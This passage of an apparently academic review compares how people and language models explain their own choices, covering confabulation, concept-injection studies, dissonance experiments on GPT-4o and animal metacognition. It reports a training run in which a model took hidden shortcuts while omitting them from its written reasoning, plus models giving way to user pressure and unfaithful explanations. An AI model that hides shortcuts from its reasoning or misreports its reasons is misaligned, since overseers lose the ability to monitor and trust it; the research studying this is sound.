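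The signal is harder to find in the human studies. The shoppers noticed nothing unusual, so they didn't report an influence and then misidentify it. The students who said "Tide" noticed nothing unusual either. The experiment with the pill and the electric shocks is a better match, at least on the usual interpretation. The participants' hearts were racing, and they apparently attributed this to the pill when the shocks were the cause.

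The two kinds of mistake also concern different things, since Nisbett and Wilson asked people what had caused a choice, whereas Lederman and Mahowald asked models what an injected thought was about. Guessing "apple" doesn't involve a theory of why something happened, and Qwen may do it simply because it treats "apple" as a typical word. When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess about injected thoughts, even though Llama rarely says "apple" when asked for a word.

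Researchers could also add observers, as in the applicant study. They would tell a second model, which had received no injection, that the first had detected an injected thought, and ask it to guess the concept. If the second model also said "apple", the first model's wrong guesses would need no special explanation. A closer test of Nisbett and Wilson's theory would inject something that changes a model's choice between two products, then ask the model to explain its choice. Detecting the injection and explaining the choice might be separate abilities.

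### Do people read their own minds as they read others'?

Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with the causes of behavior. The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends their kind of explanation to what people believe, want and decide. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that people learn about their own attitudes with the same ability they use to understand other people. If a colleague keeps looking at the clock, I conclude that she wants to leave. On this view, I find out that I want to leave in much the same way, except that I have more evidence about myself.

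If people who confabulate a motive can't tell that they are inventing it, then the feeling of looking inward doesn't prove that anyone ever does. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, reply that confabulating and introspecting feel different. They say that people who confabulate typically have little confidence in what they claim about themselves, whereas people who seem to be introspecting are sure. If Fiala and Nichols are right, low confidence could be a warning sign that an explanation is invented.

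When experimenters used a card trick to swap the photographs people had chosen, people sounded equally confident explaining real and swapped choices, which counts against the idea that they monitor their own explanations. But raters can only judge how confident someone sounds. It would be more informative to ask people how likely it is that the reason they just gave really affected their choice, then compare their answers after real and swapped choices.

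Even a clear difference in confidence wouldn't refute Carruthers. People are less sure of their interpretations of others when they have less evidence, and the same could be true when they interpret themselves, so low confidence after an invented reason might show only that the evidence was poor. Confidence would support introspection only if it distinguished people's true reasons from their false ones better than the confidence of an observer with the same evidence did.

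The model studies described here don't test whether low confidence is a sign of confabulation. The confidence studies measure how sure a model is of its answer, and the injection studies don't compare how sure it is of its right and wrong guesses about the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses come earlier in a reply, which gives no sign of hesitation, but an early guess isn't necessarily a confident one.

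Researchers could run this test fairly easily with planted hints. They could have a model explain an answer that a hint had changed, then ask it for the probability that its explanation mentions the hint. Across many answers, they could calculate how often a faithful explanation received a higher probability than an unfaithful one, as Steyvers and Peters do for right and wrong answers. A second model should rate the same explanations. If it did as well as the first, the ratings would probably reflect how plausible the explanations sounded. If the first model did much better, it would have some information about its own reasons that wasn't in the text.

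### Which human theories gain support?

The model results give Carruthers little support. Some models' apparent knowledge of their own activity could come from the text they read, which fits his view that self-knowledge is interpretation. But the models in Zou and colleagues' experiment located changes that they could not have found by reading. Steyvers and Peters report that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when interpreting uncertain statements. Models may use the same process for both, as Carruthers thinks people do, but that would not explain why people separate the two more easily.

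The results also don't support the view that people have a dedicated inner monitor. If Gemma has one, it appeared during training that rewarded better responses to users, not accurate reports of internal states. So a system can come to detect some of its own states without anyone intending it, which makes it less plausible that such an ability arises only under very special conditions. But this is little evidence about whether human evolution or upbringing produced such a monitor.

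Theories that separate noticing an influence from identifying it gain slightly more. Gemma and Qwen can detect one of their own states without being able to identify it, so a theory of human self-knowledge can't be dismissed just because it treats these as two abilities. Psychologists could look for the same division in people by giving some of them a plausible suggestion about what influenced a choice, as Lederman and Mahowald did when they put "Bread" into the conversation. If the suggestion helped people name the real influence but didn't help them tell whether there had been one, that would be evidence that the two abilities are separate in people.

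## Autonomy: experiments on free choice and social pressure

People explain their actions differently when they think they chose them freely. A student whose professor orders her to write an essay supporting higher tuition fees can explain that she wrote it because she was told to. If she agreed to write it as a favor, she needs another explanation, and she may conclude that she doesn't mind higher fees as much as she thought.

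Psychologists study the effect of free choice with *induced-compliance* experiments, in which people write an essay against their own view. The experimenter tells some of them to write it and reminds the others that they are free to refuse. Everyone then rates their view of the topic. In the textbook result, people who felt free move toward the position they argued for, while those told to write it hardly move.

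Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* attributes this to the discomfort of thinking both "I oppose higher fees" and "I have just argued for them". Changing one's attitude relieves the discomfort, and so does having been ordered to write the essay, because the order explains why one wrote it. Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior much as an observer would, with no need for discomfort. In his view, an essay is better evidence of its writer's attitude if the writer chose to write it. On both accounts, people change an attitude to make sense of something they did.

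### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and 50 neutral essays about the normal distribution. The researchers told it that it could choose which kind of essay to write about Putin, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Then, in what they presented as an unrelated task, they asked it to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions" of Putin by answering four questions on seven-point scales. It rated him much higher after writing a positive essay than after a neutral one, and much lower after a negative one.

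This could happen without any attitude change, because everything in a model's context window can influence what it writes next. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that such carryover shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice, so their second study, with 900 essays, compared offering a choice with plainly demanding the essay. The table gives the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

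| Essay | Model ordered to write it | Model offered a choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Compared with the neutral essay, a positive essay raised the ratings by 0.95 under orders and 1.24 with a choice. A negative essay lowered them by 0.81 under orders and 1.09 with a choice. The shifts under orders were about three quarters as large as those with a choice.

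Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of the human sense of self, though they don't think it is conscious and suspect it is mimicking people. They also tested a more mundane explanation, that the model wrote better essays when it had a choice and was therefore more persuaded by them. Claude 3.5 rated the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result.

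Dissonance theory predicts that a writer's attitude will shift when the essay conflicts with it. GPT-4o's ratings moved in both directions, so either its initial attitude was near neutral and neither essay conflicted with it much, or one of the essays agreed with it.

It is misleading to describe the effects as far larger than those in people, as the researchers do, because they use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Answers from 150 runs of one model are likely to be much more alike than answers from 150 different people. Dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger *d*, even if the model's ratings moved no further than people's did.

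### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) reports three replications of the first study. In some runs the model wrote the essay, and in others the researchers supplied it in the user's message. The model's ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. Someone who reads another person's essay hasn't done anything inconsistent with their own views, so dissonance can't explain the shift when the researchers supplied the essay.

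These experiments give good reason to doubt that the first study is evidence of a self. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat its comparison between choice and orders, which is the main evidence for a self. They argue that models often react strongly to small, arbitrary changes in a prompt, so a difference between two wordings doesn't need a self to explain it. That is a sensible default, but the difference between choice and orders went in the direction dissonance theory predicts for both kinds of essay, which makes it look less arbitrary.

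They also note that every effect in a language model works through its context window, so the context window isn't a rival explanation for any particular effect. This is true, just as every effect in a person works through neurons and psychologists can still describe some of those effects as attitude change. Hussain, Mata and Wulff make a similar complaint in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* about critics who call models "just next-token predictors" without saying which capacity the models lack.

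In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, since they had claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. More data could settle whether a model's own essay influences it more than someone else's does. To test whether choice matters because the model has anything like a self, researchers could give it another writer's essay and say that the writer either chose to write it or was ordered to. If the model's ratings of Putin changed more after the essay described as freely chosen, the choice effect wouldn't depend on the model having made the choice.

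### The same experiment in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest induced-compliance experiment on people, with 4,898 participants recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It did not find the effect of choice. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) nevertheless introduced the GPT-4o study by remarking that AI can apparently rival humans at being irrational.

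In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. Experimenters simply told the first group to begin. They reminded the second group that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing to do it, and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. All three groups then rated their agreement with raising fees from 1 to 9.

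After exclusions, 3,822 students remained. Having a choice made no detectable difference: average agreement was 2.60 among those who had freely argued for higher fees and 2.66 among those ordered to do so (*d* = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for higher fees seemed to make people slightly more favorable to higher fees (*d* = 0.26).

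The students who argued for higher fees also reported more discomfort and conflict while writing than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts, but again choice made no difference. Among those who wrote freely, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favorable to higher fees. This is some evidence against the idea that discomfort drives the change, though strong opponents of higher fees may have felt worse while writing and been harder to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

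### Did the students under orders feel ordered?

Eddie Harmon-Jones, who also worked on the GPT-4o study, and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students under orders still felt fairly free. These students rated how free they had felt to refuse at an average of 4.44 on a nine-point scale, close to the midpoint, compared with 6.50 for students given a choice about the same essay. Both groups might therefore have experienced dissonance. Other critics suggested that people now feel freer in experiments because consent forms emphasize that participation is voluntary. These critics also found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer ended up viewing higher fees more favorably.

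In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that strong opinions could instead explain this last pattern, since students who held them may have felt less free and also been less likely to change their minds. They found nine earlier studies in which the group under orders had felt even freer, yet the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory.

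The objection also depends on something like a threshold, where an order prevents attitude change only when people feel they have almost no choice. The experimenters did create a gap of about two points in how free people felt. Based on the confidence interval, this gap had an effect of at most 0.04, or 0.11 when the researchers measured change from an attitude survey taken weeks earlier. If the effect grew steadily with the feeling of freedom, even a gap twice as wide would produce only a small effect. Sleegers and colleagues note that researchers have never agreed on whether the relationship is gradual or all-or-nothing.

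The older evidence is also weak. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments with essays and choice, and the median group had 13.5 participants. The 1983 experiment they based the replication on had ten people per group and reported a *d* of 2.40. A researcher needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology, and none of the earlier experiments had that many.

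The dispute continues. In 2025, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues published recommendations for laboratory experiments under the title "Valid replications require valid methods". Replication Index responded under the same title, asking whether the original studies don't need valid methods too. The replication is the best single test so far, but it used only one kind of task, so it can't rule out an effect of choice in others.

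Nisbett and Wilson also relied on the older essay experiments. Their claim that people ordered to write an essay kept their old opinions now looks doubtful. Their more important point, that people who changed their minds misremembered what they used to think, doesn't depend on that claim.

### Learning the effect from text

GPT-4o therefore showed the textbook effect of choice more clearly than thousands of people did. We would expect this if the model had learned from published psychology, whereas if it had acquired a human process, we would expect its results to be closer to people's.

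The model had plenty of material about cognitive dissonance to learn from. Vaidis and colleagues note that most psychology textbooks discuss it, and Lehr and colleagues used a standard instruction from the human experiments. Models can also answer differently when a test is recognizable. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that OpenAI's o1 gave answers in the hazardous range on an alcohol questionnaire, but scored lower when the questionnaire was recognizable as an alcohol test.

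Lehr and colleagues saw no obvious reason to expect dissonance to be embedded in language, but they conclude that on some level it must be, because the model shows the effect. However, ordinary writing reflects the common-sense expectation that people mean what they freely choose to say. That expectation might be enough to produce the effect in the model, even if language contains nothing about how attitudes really change.

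In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked people to judge what the writers of essays about Fidel Castro really thought of him. Readers usually took an essay as a sign of its writer's opinion even when they knew the writer had been given no choice, and more so when they thought the writer had chosen the position. GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern, shifting a lot when the model had no choice and more when it had one. The model may have been continuing the conversation as a reader would expect its author to. If so, its ratings are better evidence of what people expect of a writer than of how writing affects a person.

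The comparison with the human replication isn't exact. Students have a personal stake in tuition fees, and if the replication's critics are right, people might still show a choice effect under stricter orders. Researchers could test the textbook explanation more directly by training a model on text with discussions of dissonance removed. This would be much easier than removing every passage where people explain themselves. If the model still showed the choice effect, it couldn't have learned the effect from descriptions of the experiments, though it could still have learned the common-sense expectation.

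### Giving way to a user

Openly disagreeing with a model has a much stronger effect than offering it a choice. Most models Wu tested corrected a user who calmly misstated which of two chatbot responses they had preferred. In another version, the user stated the model's preference correctly but explicitly pressured it to change. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving up the original preference was 91.4%. The user had just repeated the preference, so the models can't have lost track of it. Wu attributes the change to compliance.

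Giving way to a user's disagreement isn't always a mistake, because the disagreement is some evidence about which response is more helpful to that user. For self-explanation, the reason the model then gives matters more. If it says "I changed my answer because you disagreed", the explanation is probably faithful. If it cites new merits in the other response and doesn't mention the pressure, it leaves out the decisive cause, as models often do with planted hints. The 91.4% is the rate of changed preferences and doesn't measure how often explanations left out the pressure.

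People also adjust their opinions to their audience. Philip Tetlock studied *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else. People who knew the other person's opinion tended to shift toward it, while those who didn't tended to think about the issue in a more complex and self-critical way. Some psychologists similarly explain the dissonance experiments as *self-presentation*, or managing the impression one makes. On this view, participants report a new attitude to avoid looking inconsistent.

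A person can agree with the boss in a meeting but keep a different opinion, which they may tell a friend afterwards. We could try a similar test on a model by asking it again in a new conversation. It would probably return to its first preference, because the new conversation starts from the same weights without the pressure. But this wouldn't show that the model had privately kept that preference while it was agreeing with the user.

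### When candor is costly

A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to private thoughts that researchers can easily read, but training can change what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in discussion didn't mean that it took fewer.

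Suppose two responses take the same shortcut and reach the same answer, but only one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. The penalty lowers that response's score, so training makes the model more likely to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning. Solving the problem properly also avoids the penalty, but may be harder to learn.

An office that fined employees for admitting to shortcuts might get a similar result. But the employees would know what they were hiding and could admit it if the fines stopped. The model may not have decided to hide anything, because training can favor reasoning that omits the shortcut even if the model never considers whether to mention it. Google's result suggests studying whether punishing people for admitting to a behavior reduces the behavior or only the admissions. It doesn't show that people leave out reasons by the same process as the model.

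Participants in experiments on people's explanations usually have something at stake, if only the experimenter's good opinion. A participant who omits an embarrassing cause may be unaware of it or may be leaving it out from tact. Researchers can make tactful omissions less likely by keeping answers anonymous or rewarding accuracy. With a model, they have to consider both who is asking and which explanations were rewarded during training.

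### Explanations that people live up to

An explanation can also be a commitment. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person asked whether she believes it will rain normally answers by thinking about the weather, not by examining her mind. In answering, she makes up her mind and becomes responsible for the belief. Moran thinks this is why her word about what she believes has special authority, even if she isn't an especially good observer of herself.

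Victoria McGeer places more emphasis on what happens after people describe themselves. In *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) and earlier work, she argues that people use talk of beliefs and reasons to regulate themselves and one another, as well as to describe and predict. If someone tells her friends that she values punctuality, they can hold her to it, and she can make the description true by turning up on time.

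Suppose a man leaves a party because he is bored, but says he is trying to get more sleep. His explanation is false, even if saying it leads him to go to bed earlier and so makes it a fairly good guide to his later behavior. We can judge the explanation as a commitment by what he does next, but to judge it as a report we have to look at what caused him to leave.

Some experiments suggest that explaining a view can change people's later attitudes, even if they never held that view. Wu cites research in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of participants' answers about political issues and asked only some participants to give arguments for the answers they now appeared to have given. Attitudes shifted in both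 groups, but considerably more among those who had given arguments. They may have felt committed to what they had said, or their own arguments may have persuaded them, as may have happened with the students who wrote about tuition fees.

Within a conversation, a model's earlier statements can similarly influence its later ones. Google's Gemma changed its first answer less often when it could see that answer labeled as its own. But in Cummins and colleagues' experiments, an essay from the user also changed the model's ratings, so a model can appear consistent without treating the earlier statement as its own. And if models usually abandon a preference when a user disagrees, they weren't very committed to it. Nobody had asked Wu's models to stand by their choices, so a fairer test would ask a model to state a principle and then press it to violate that principle.

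### Is there anyone to keep the commitment?

A commitment usually requires someone who is still there later to keep it. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that current language models lack such a *persistent subject*. The argument is about introspection, but it affects commitments at least as much. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Introspection takes time, so it requires a subject who continues to exist while it happens.
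2. Even if there is no fixed inner self, a subject persists only through the right psychological connections, such as memories, lasting beliefs and lasting desires.
3. Each step of a conversation with a model is a separate event, and different computers may handle different steps. What links them is a record of the text.
4. A record of the text isn't the right kind of connection.
5. So a model has no persistent subject that could introspect.

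Zakharova accepts that models may have rich internal representations and that some have memory across conversations. A novelist can write a detailed diary for a character who says "I" without bringing the character into existence. In the same way, a model can play an introspective character without anyone introspecting.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The second comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whatever its cause. By that standard, it wouldn't matter that a model's continuity passes through stored text or between data centers, but it would matter how much the text preserves. The model's weights also preserve stable tendencies for much longer than any conversation lasts. But all of the model's conversations share the same weights, and a promise made in one conversation doesn't change them.

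Zakharova has a separate argument for readers who think a subject lasting only a moment could introspect. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. But when Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to estimate its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, it did so by examining text it had written, which it could have done with anyone's text.

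This is a good objection to the temperature experiment as evidence of introspection. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. The objection applies less well to the experiments in which models located an injected concept, because the visible text contained no clue to the concept's location. But it applies to many commitments. If a model reads "I will check every source" in its context window, it may be unable to tell whether it wrote that sentence or someone inserted it.

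### What long-running agents change

Many models now work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by using tools and keeping notes. Suppose an agent chooses a slow database on Monday and records that it did so because losing data would be worse than waiting. On Thursday, it can read the note and reject a faster but riskier backup system. Its explanation then shapes its later work, and the people who assigned the task can hold it to that reason.

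The agent can still be committed to an aim that came from those people, just as a builder who takes on a client's aims can promise to finish by June. The agent's reliance on written records doesn't matter much either, since a company can keep a promise through its files after everyone who made the promise has left. But a company remains answerable for breaking a promise, while an agent may cease to exist when its task ends. Anyone can also copy the agent's notes to a second agent, which would then appear to have the same commitment without having made it.

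By Zakharova's standard, longer notes are still only a record. But researchers can test whether an agent's explanations guide its later conduct without deciding whether the agent is a subject. They could have some agents choose a database and explain why, and have others choose without explaining. A third group would have the principle from those explanations in their notes, attributed to another agent. Later, each agent would face a different decision in which the same principle favored the more expensive option. If agents followed the principle more often when they had stated it themselves, and kept following it when a user objected, their explanations would be working somewhat like commitments.

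People could take a version of the same test. Their memories are harder to edit than an agent's notes, but the experiments that reversed people's political answers came close to doing this. People often defended positions they had never taken, so a tendency to adopt someone else's words as one's own wouldn't by itself distinguish an agent from a person.

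## What a valid comparison between people and models would require

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how to tell whether an animal's mind does something the way ours does. They can't ask a monkey why it chose a picture, so they look for experiments in which rival explanations of its behavior predict different results. People and language models can explain their choices, but those explanations may be inaccurate, so comparing people with models requires the same kind of experiment.

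### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then repeated what worked, without understanding how the latch worked. In 1894 he proposed a rule, known as *Morgan's canon*, that psychologists shouldn't explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could have produced it.

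Many psychologists treat Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, though according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan warned that a simple explanation needn't be true. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that there are several kinds of simplicity, which can favor opposite conclusions. If chimpanzees and people solve a problem in similar ways, crediting chimpanzees with only a lower faculty gives a simpler account of their minds but may give a more complicated account of their evolution, because two abilities would have had to evolve separately instead of both species inheriting one. Sober also thinks underestimating an animal is as much a mistake as overestimating it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, quote his remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism."

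Sober has since defended Morgan's reasoning, though not the canon itself. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) say that this reasoning rests on two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. The first assumption is unreliable for language models, because training can produce an advanced skill without the simpler ones that people would need for it. For example, ChatGPT Voice could presumably explain what working memory is, but it couldn't keep a number in mind for a guessing game.

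In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes several versions of the rule. A conservative psychologist accepts the lower explanation whenever the data fit both, while a restrained one only declines to accept the higher explanation until experiments have excluded the lower. The difference matters for self-explanation because making up a plausible reason counts as lower than looking inward. When the data fit both explanations, someone following the conservative version would conclude that people and models both make up their reasons, but that similarity would come from the rule, not from an experiment that could distinguish the two. Fitzpatrick rejects both versions and argues that researchers should stay neutral until the evidence favors one explanation, higher or lower.

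### Fair tests of unequal subjects

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) warns against *anthropofabulation*, which means judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, researchers have compared children who sat on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through Plexiglas. Buckner thinks critics of AI make a similar mistake when they complain that neural networks can't explain their decisions, because the complaint assumes that people can simply look inward and report the causes of theirs.

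This warning is useful, but researchers can overcorrect. Buckner's evidence against human introspection includes split-brain patients and choice blindness, which don't show how often people confabulate. The people choosing homes also did better than observers who had seen every choice. A comparison needs a measured human score, since overestimating or underestimating people's introspection would bias it.

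The score also has to measure how accurate the explanations are. Buckner describes a program that played the video game *Frogger* and justified its moves with reasons learned from human players. Viewers found these reasons more satisfying than more accurate accounts of what the program was doing.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks researchers to separate *competence*, what a system knows or can do in principle, from *performance*, what it does in a particular test. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Sometimes a difference remains even in a fairer test. A chimpanzee's vocal tract isn't suited to English, so researchers taught one called Nim sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but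 never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task for each when identical materials would be unfair. In one experiment, people saw patterns of visual noise that an image classifier had labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifier could choose only from a fixed list of labels, and when people also had to choose from a few of those labels, they tended to agree with it.

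Adapting the task matters when it uses planted hints. Leading models now ignore many hints that swayed older ones, while people may hardly notice a line of metadata that changes a model's answer. Researchers should therefore match hints by effect, choosing one for people and one for models that each shift about 20% of choices, even if the hints look different.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model fails a test because it lacks the ability in question. An earlier study found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

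A model might similarly leave a hint out of its explanation because nobody made clear that hints were relevant. But this claim needs its own evidence. Otherwise, as Millière and Buckner point out, a theorist can protect a favorite theory indefinitely by blaming any failure on the test. Researchers can easily check this claim by telling people and models that the explanation should include anything that affected the choice, then seeing whether the omissions stop.

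Millière and Rathkopf also criticize *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it solves a problem differently from people. They are right if the question is whether a model can add, or explain itself. But differences in mechanism do matter when the question is whether a finding transfers to people. A calculator is competent at arithmetic, yet we can learn almost nothing from it about how children carry the one. Someone can therefore reject a conclusion about people because the mechanisms differ without denying that the model is competent.

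### Animals that can decline a test

Such disputes get settled slowly, as research on animal metacognition shows. An animal can't say that it is unsure, so experimenters let it act on its uncertainty.

In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with a bottlenose dolphin that had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for lower tones. A third paddle let it skip the trial and get an easier one. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones just under 2,100 hertz, which it found hard to classify. People who took the same test behaved very similarly.

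The dolphin may have felt unsure, but it could also have learned that the third paddle led to better results for tones in that range, since trials with those tones had often ended without a reward. Learning this would take no more self-monitoring than learning that some tones are high and others low.

Robert Hampton published a test in 2001 that is harder to pass with such a rule. Two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture and, after a delay, could take or decline a memory test in which they had to find that picture among four. They had this choice on most trials, but on some they had to take the test. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory ones. When Hampton left out the first picture, so that they had nothing to remember, they declined much more often.

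The monkeys chose before they saw the four pictures, so they weren't reacting to a test that looked difficult. A simple cue could still have helped. If a monkey was scratching itself when the picture appeared, it might have learned that declining was the better choice after scratching. Someone watching the monkey could have used the same cue, so testing how well an observer can predict the monkey's accuracy from its behavior would give some idea of how much such a cue explains.

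A rule about particular tones or pictures is useless in an unfamiliar task. Researchers therefore devised transfer tests, though "transfer" has a different sense there than in this report. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace taught two monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, such as picking out the longest line. In 2007 they reported that the monkeys, when moved to a memory task, soon bet more on right answers than on wrong ones. Smith's group delayed the results until the end of a block of trials, so that a monkey couldn't easily connect a reward with a particular picture. At least one monkey still declined the hard trials.

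Even these results have other possible explanations. Animals may hesitate before wrong answers in every task, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after hesitating in a task with lines could do the same in a task with photographs. In 2012 Mike Le Pelley showed that a simple model of learning from rewards could also reproduce results with delayed feedback.

Carruthers, who thinks that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, argued in 2008 that animals could produce all the existing results without thinking about their own states. Citing Morgan's canon, he concluded that we should refuse to credit them with metacognition. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism", because a simple explanation can be possible without being right. The criticism seems fair, but it doesn't show that the monkeys were monitoring their memories. To find out, we need experiments that separate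 the two explanations, like the compulsory tests and the unfamiliar tasks.

Hampton's method would work for self-explanation. Researchers could let people and models decline to explain a choice in exchange for a smaller reward on some trials, and require an explanation on others. If participants know when they lack a good explanation, the explanations they volunteer should be more accurate than the ones they are required to give. To check whether participants were only following visible cues, researchers could have observers decide which explanations to decline on their behalf. For models, the instructions could assign points to each outcome instead of offering a material reward.

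### One experiment for people and models

The following design combines these rules with the lessons of earlier experiments on self-explanation.

1. Each participant makes 100 choices between pairs of invented gadgets and writes brief notes before each choice. Software randomly varies the gadgets' features and adds planted influences, such as a "popular" badge.
2. Half the participants choose as they like. The others follow assigned priorities, such as those of a client who cares most about battery life.
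3. Afterwards, participants say in their own words what affected their choices. They then see pairs of influences, such as the badge and the battery life, and say which had more effect. Half can reread their notes.
4. Observers go through the same 100 choices, with the assigned priorities and any notes that the participant could reread. They answer the same questions about the participant.
5. Other outsiders answer from a general description of the experiment alone, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did.

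Random assignment lets researchers identify what influenced someone's choices. If someone picks the gadget with the badge 70% of the time, the badge changed some of those choices, because the gadgets with and without it were equally good on average. A hundred choices give only a rough estimate of each influence's effect, so researchers should leave out pairs of influences with nearly equal effects. Someone guessing which influence had the larger effect would be correct for about half of the remaining pairs.

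Observers can read the assigned priorities as easily as participants can, so these priorities also provide a check on the observers. If participants name them much more accurately, the observers were probably careless or less able, and their other scores are suspect too.

People and models should work from comparable records. A person whose notes are gone still remembers some of what she was thinking, so researchers could question some people immediately and others a week later, when they remember less. With models, researchers would delete the chain of thought, as Wu did in the experiment on swapped chatbot responses. They would also run one version with the choices removed.

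The materials should be new. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4 did much worse than advertised on programming problems that weren't in its training text. Searching that text for exact wording isn't enough, because the search would miss paraphrases of test items. Invented gadgets help, but a model's training text still includes plenty about badges and batteries. Researchers could go further by first showing participants that gadgets marked with a made-up symbol tend to break. The symbol should then influence participants' choices, and observers who don't know about the earlier lesson would have no common-sense theory that predicts this.

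A valid comparison would test several models from different developers. Some should be base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained to be assistants. If a resemblance to people appeared only after assistant training, it might come from what human raters reward. Base models often don't answer questions directly, so a fair test would show them completed examples first, or compare the probabilities they assign to "the badge mattered more" and "the battery mattered more". Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of grammar in which comparing probabilities often revealed more ability than asking models for a judgment.

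### Reading the scores

The most informative number is the difference between participants and their informed observers:

margin = participant's accuracy − observer's accuracy.

The scores below are invented. They show people and two imaginary models choosing freely.

| | Notes | Participant | Observer | Margin |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | Visible | 80% | 76% | +4 |
| People | Hidden | 70% | 56% | +14 |
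| Model A | Visible | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Model A | Hidden | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Model B | Visible | 80% | 75% | +5 |
| Model B | Hidden | 70% | 57% | +13 |

If researchers looked only at accuracy, people and both models would seem the same. But anyone who reads model A's record can explain its choices as well as it does, so its resemblance to people is superficial. People and model B both have an advantage over their observers that nearly disappears when the observers can read their notes. We would expect this if people and model B both retained information about their choices that the notes partly reveal.

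To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in people's margin from 4 to 14 points, each of the four human scores would need to rest on about

n = 0.80 × (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 630

independent judgments. Here 0.10 is the change, 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance of detection, and 0.80 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four accuracy scores. The real number would be higher, because several answers from one person aren't independent.

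Even the match between people and model B wouldn't establish a shared mechanism. People might remember how they weighed the gadgets, while the model might draw on a stored preference. Disrupting any memory of the deliberation could help distinguish these mechanisms. If a woman has to hold a seven-digit number in mind while choosing, she may remember less of her deliberation even if she chooses the same gadgets. Her explanations should then get worse if they depend on that memory, but not if she just knows her tastes. Researchers could likewise disturb a model's cached states from its earlier choices and see whether its explanations get worse.

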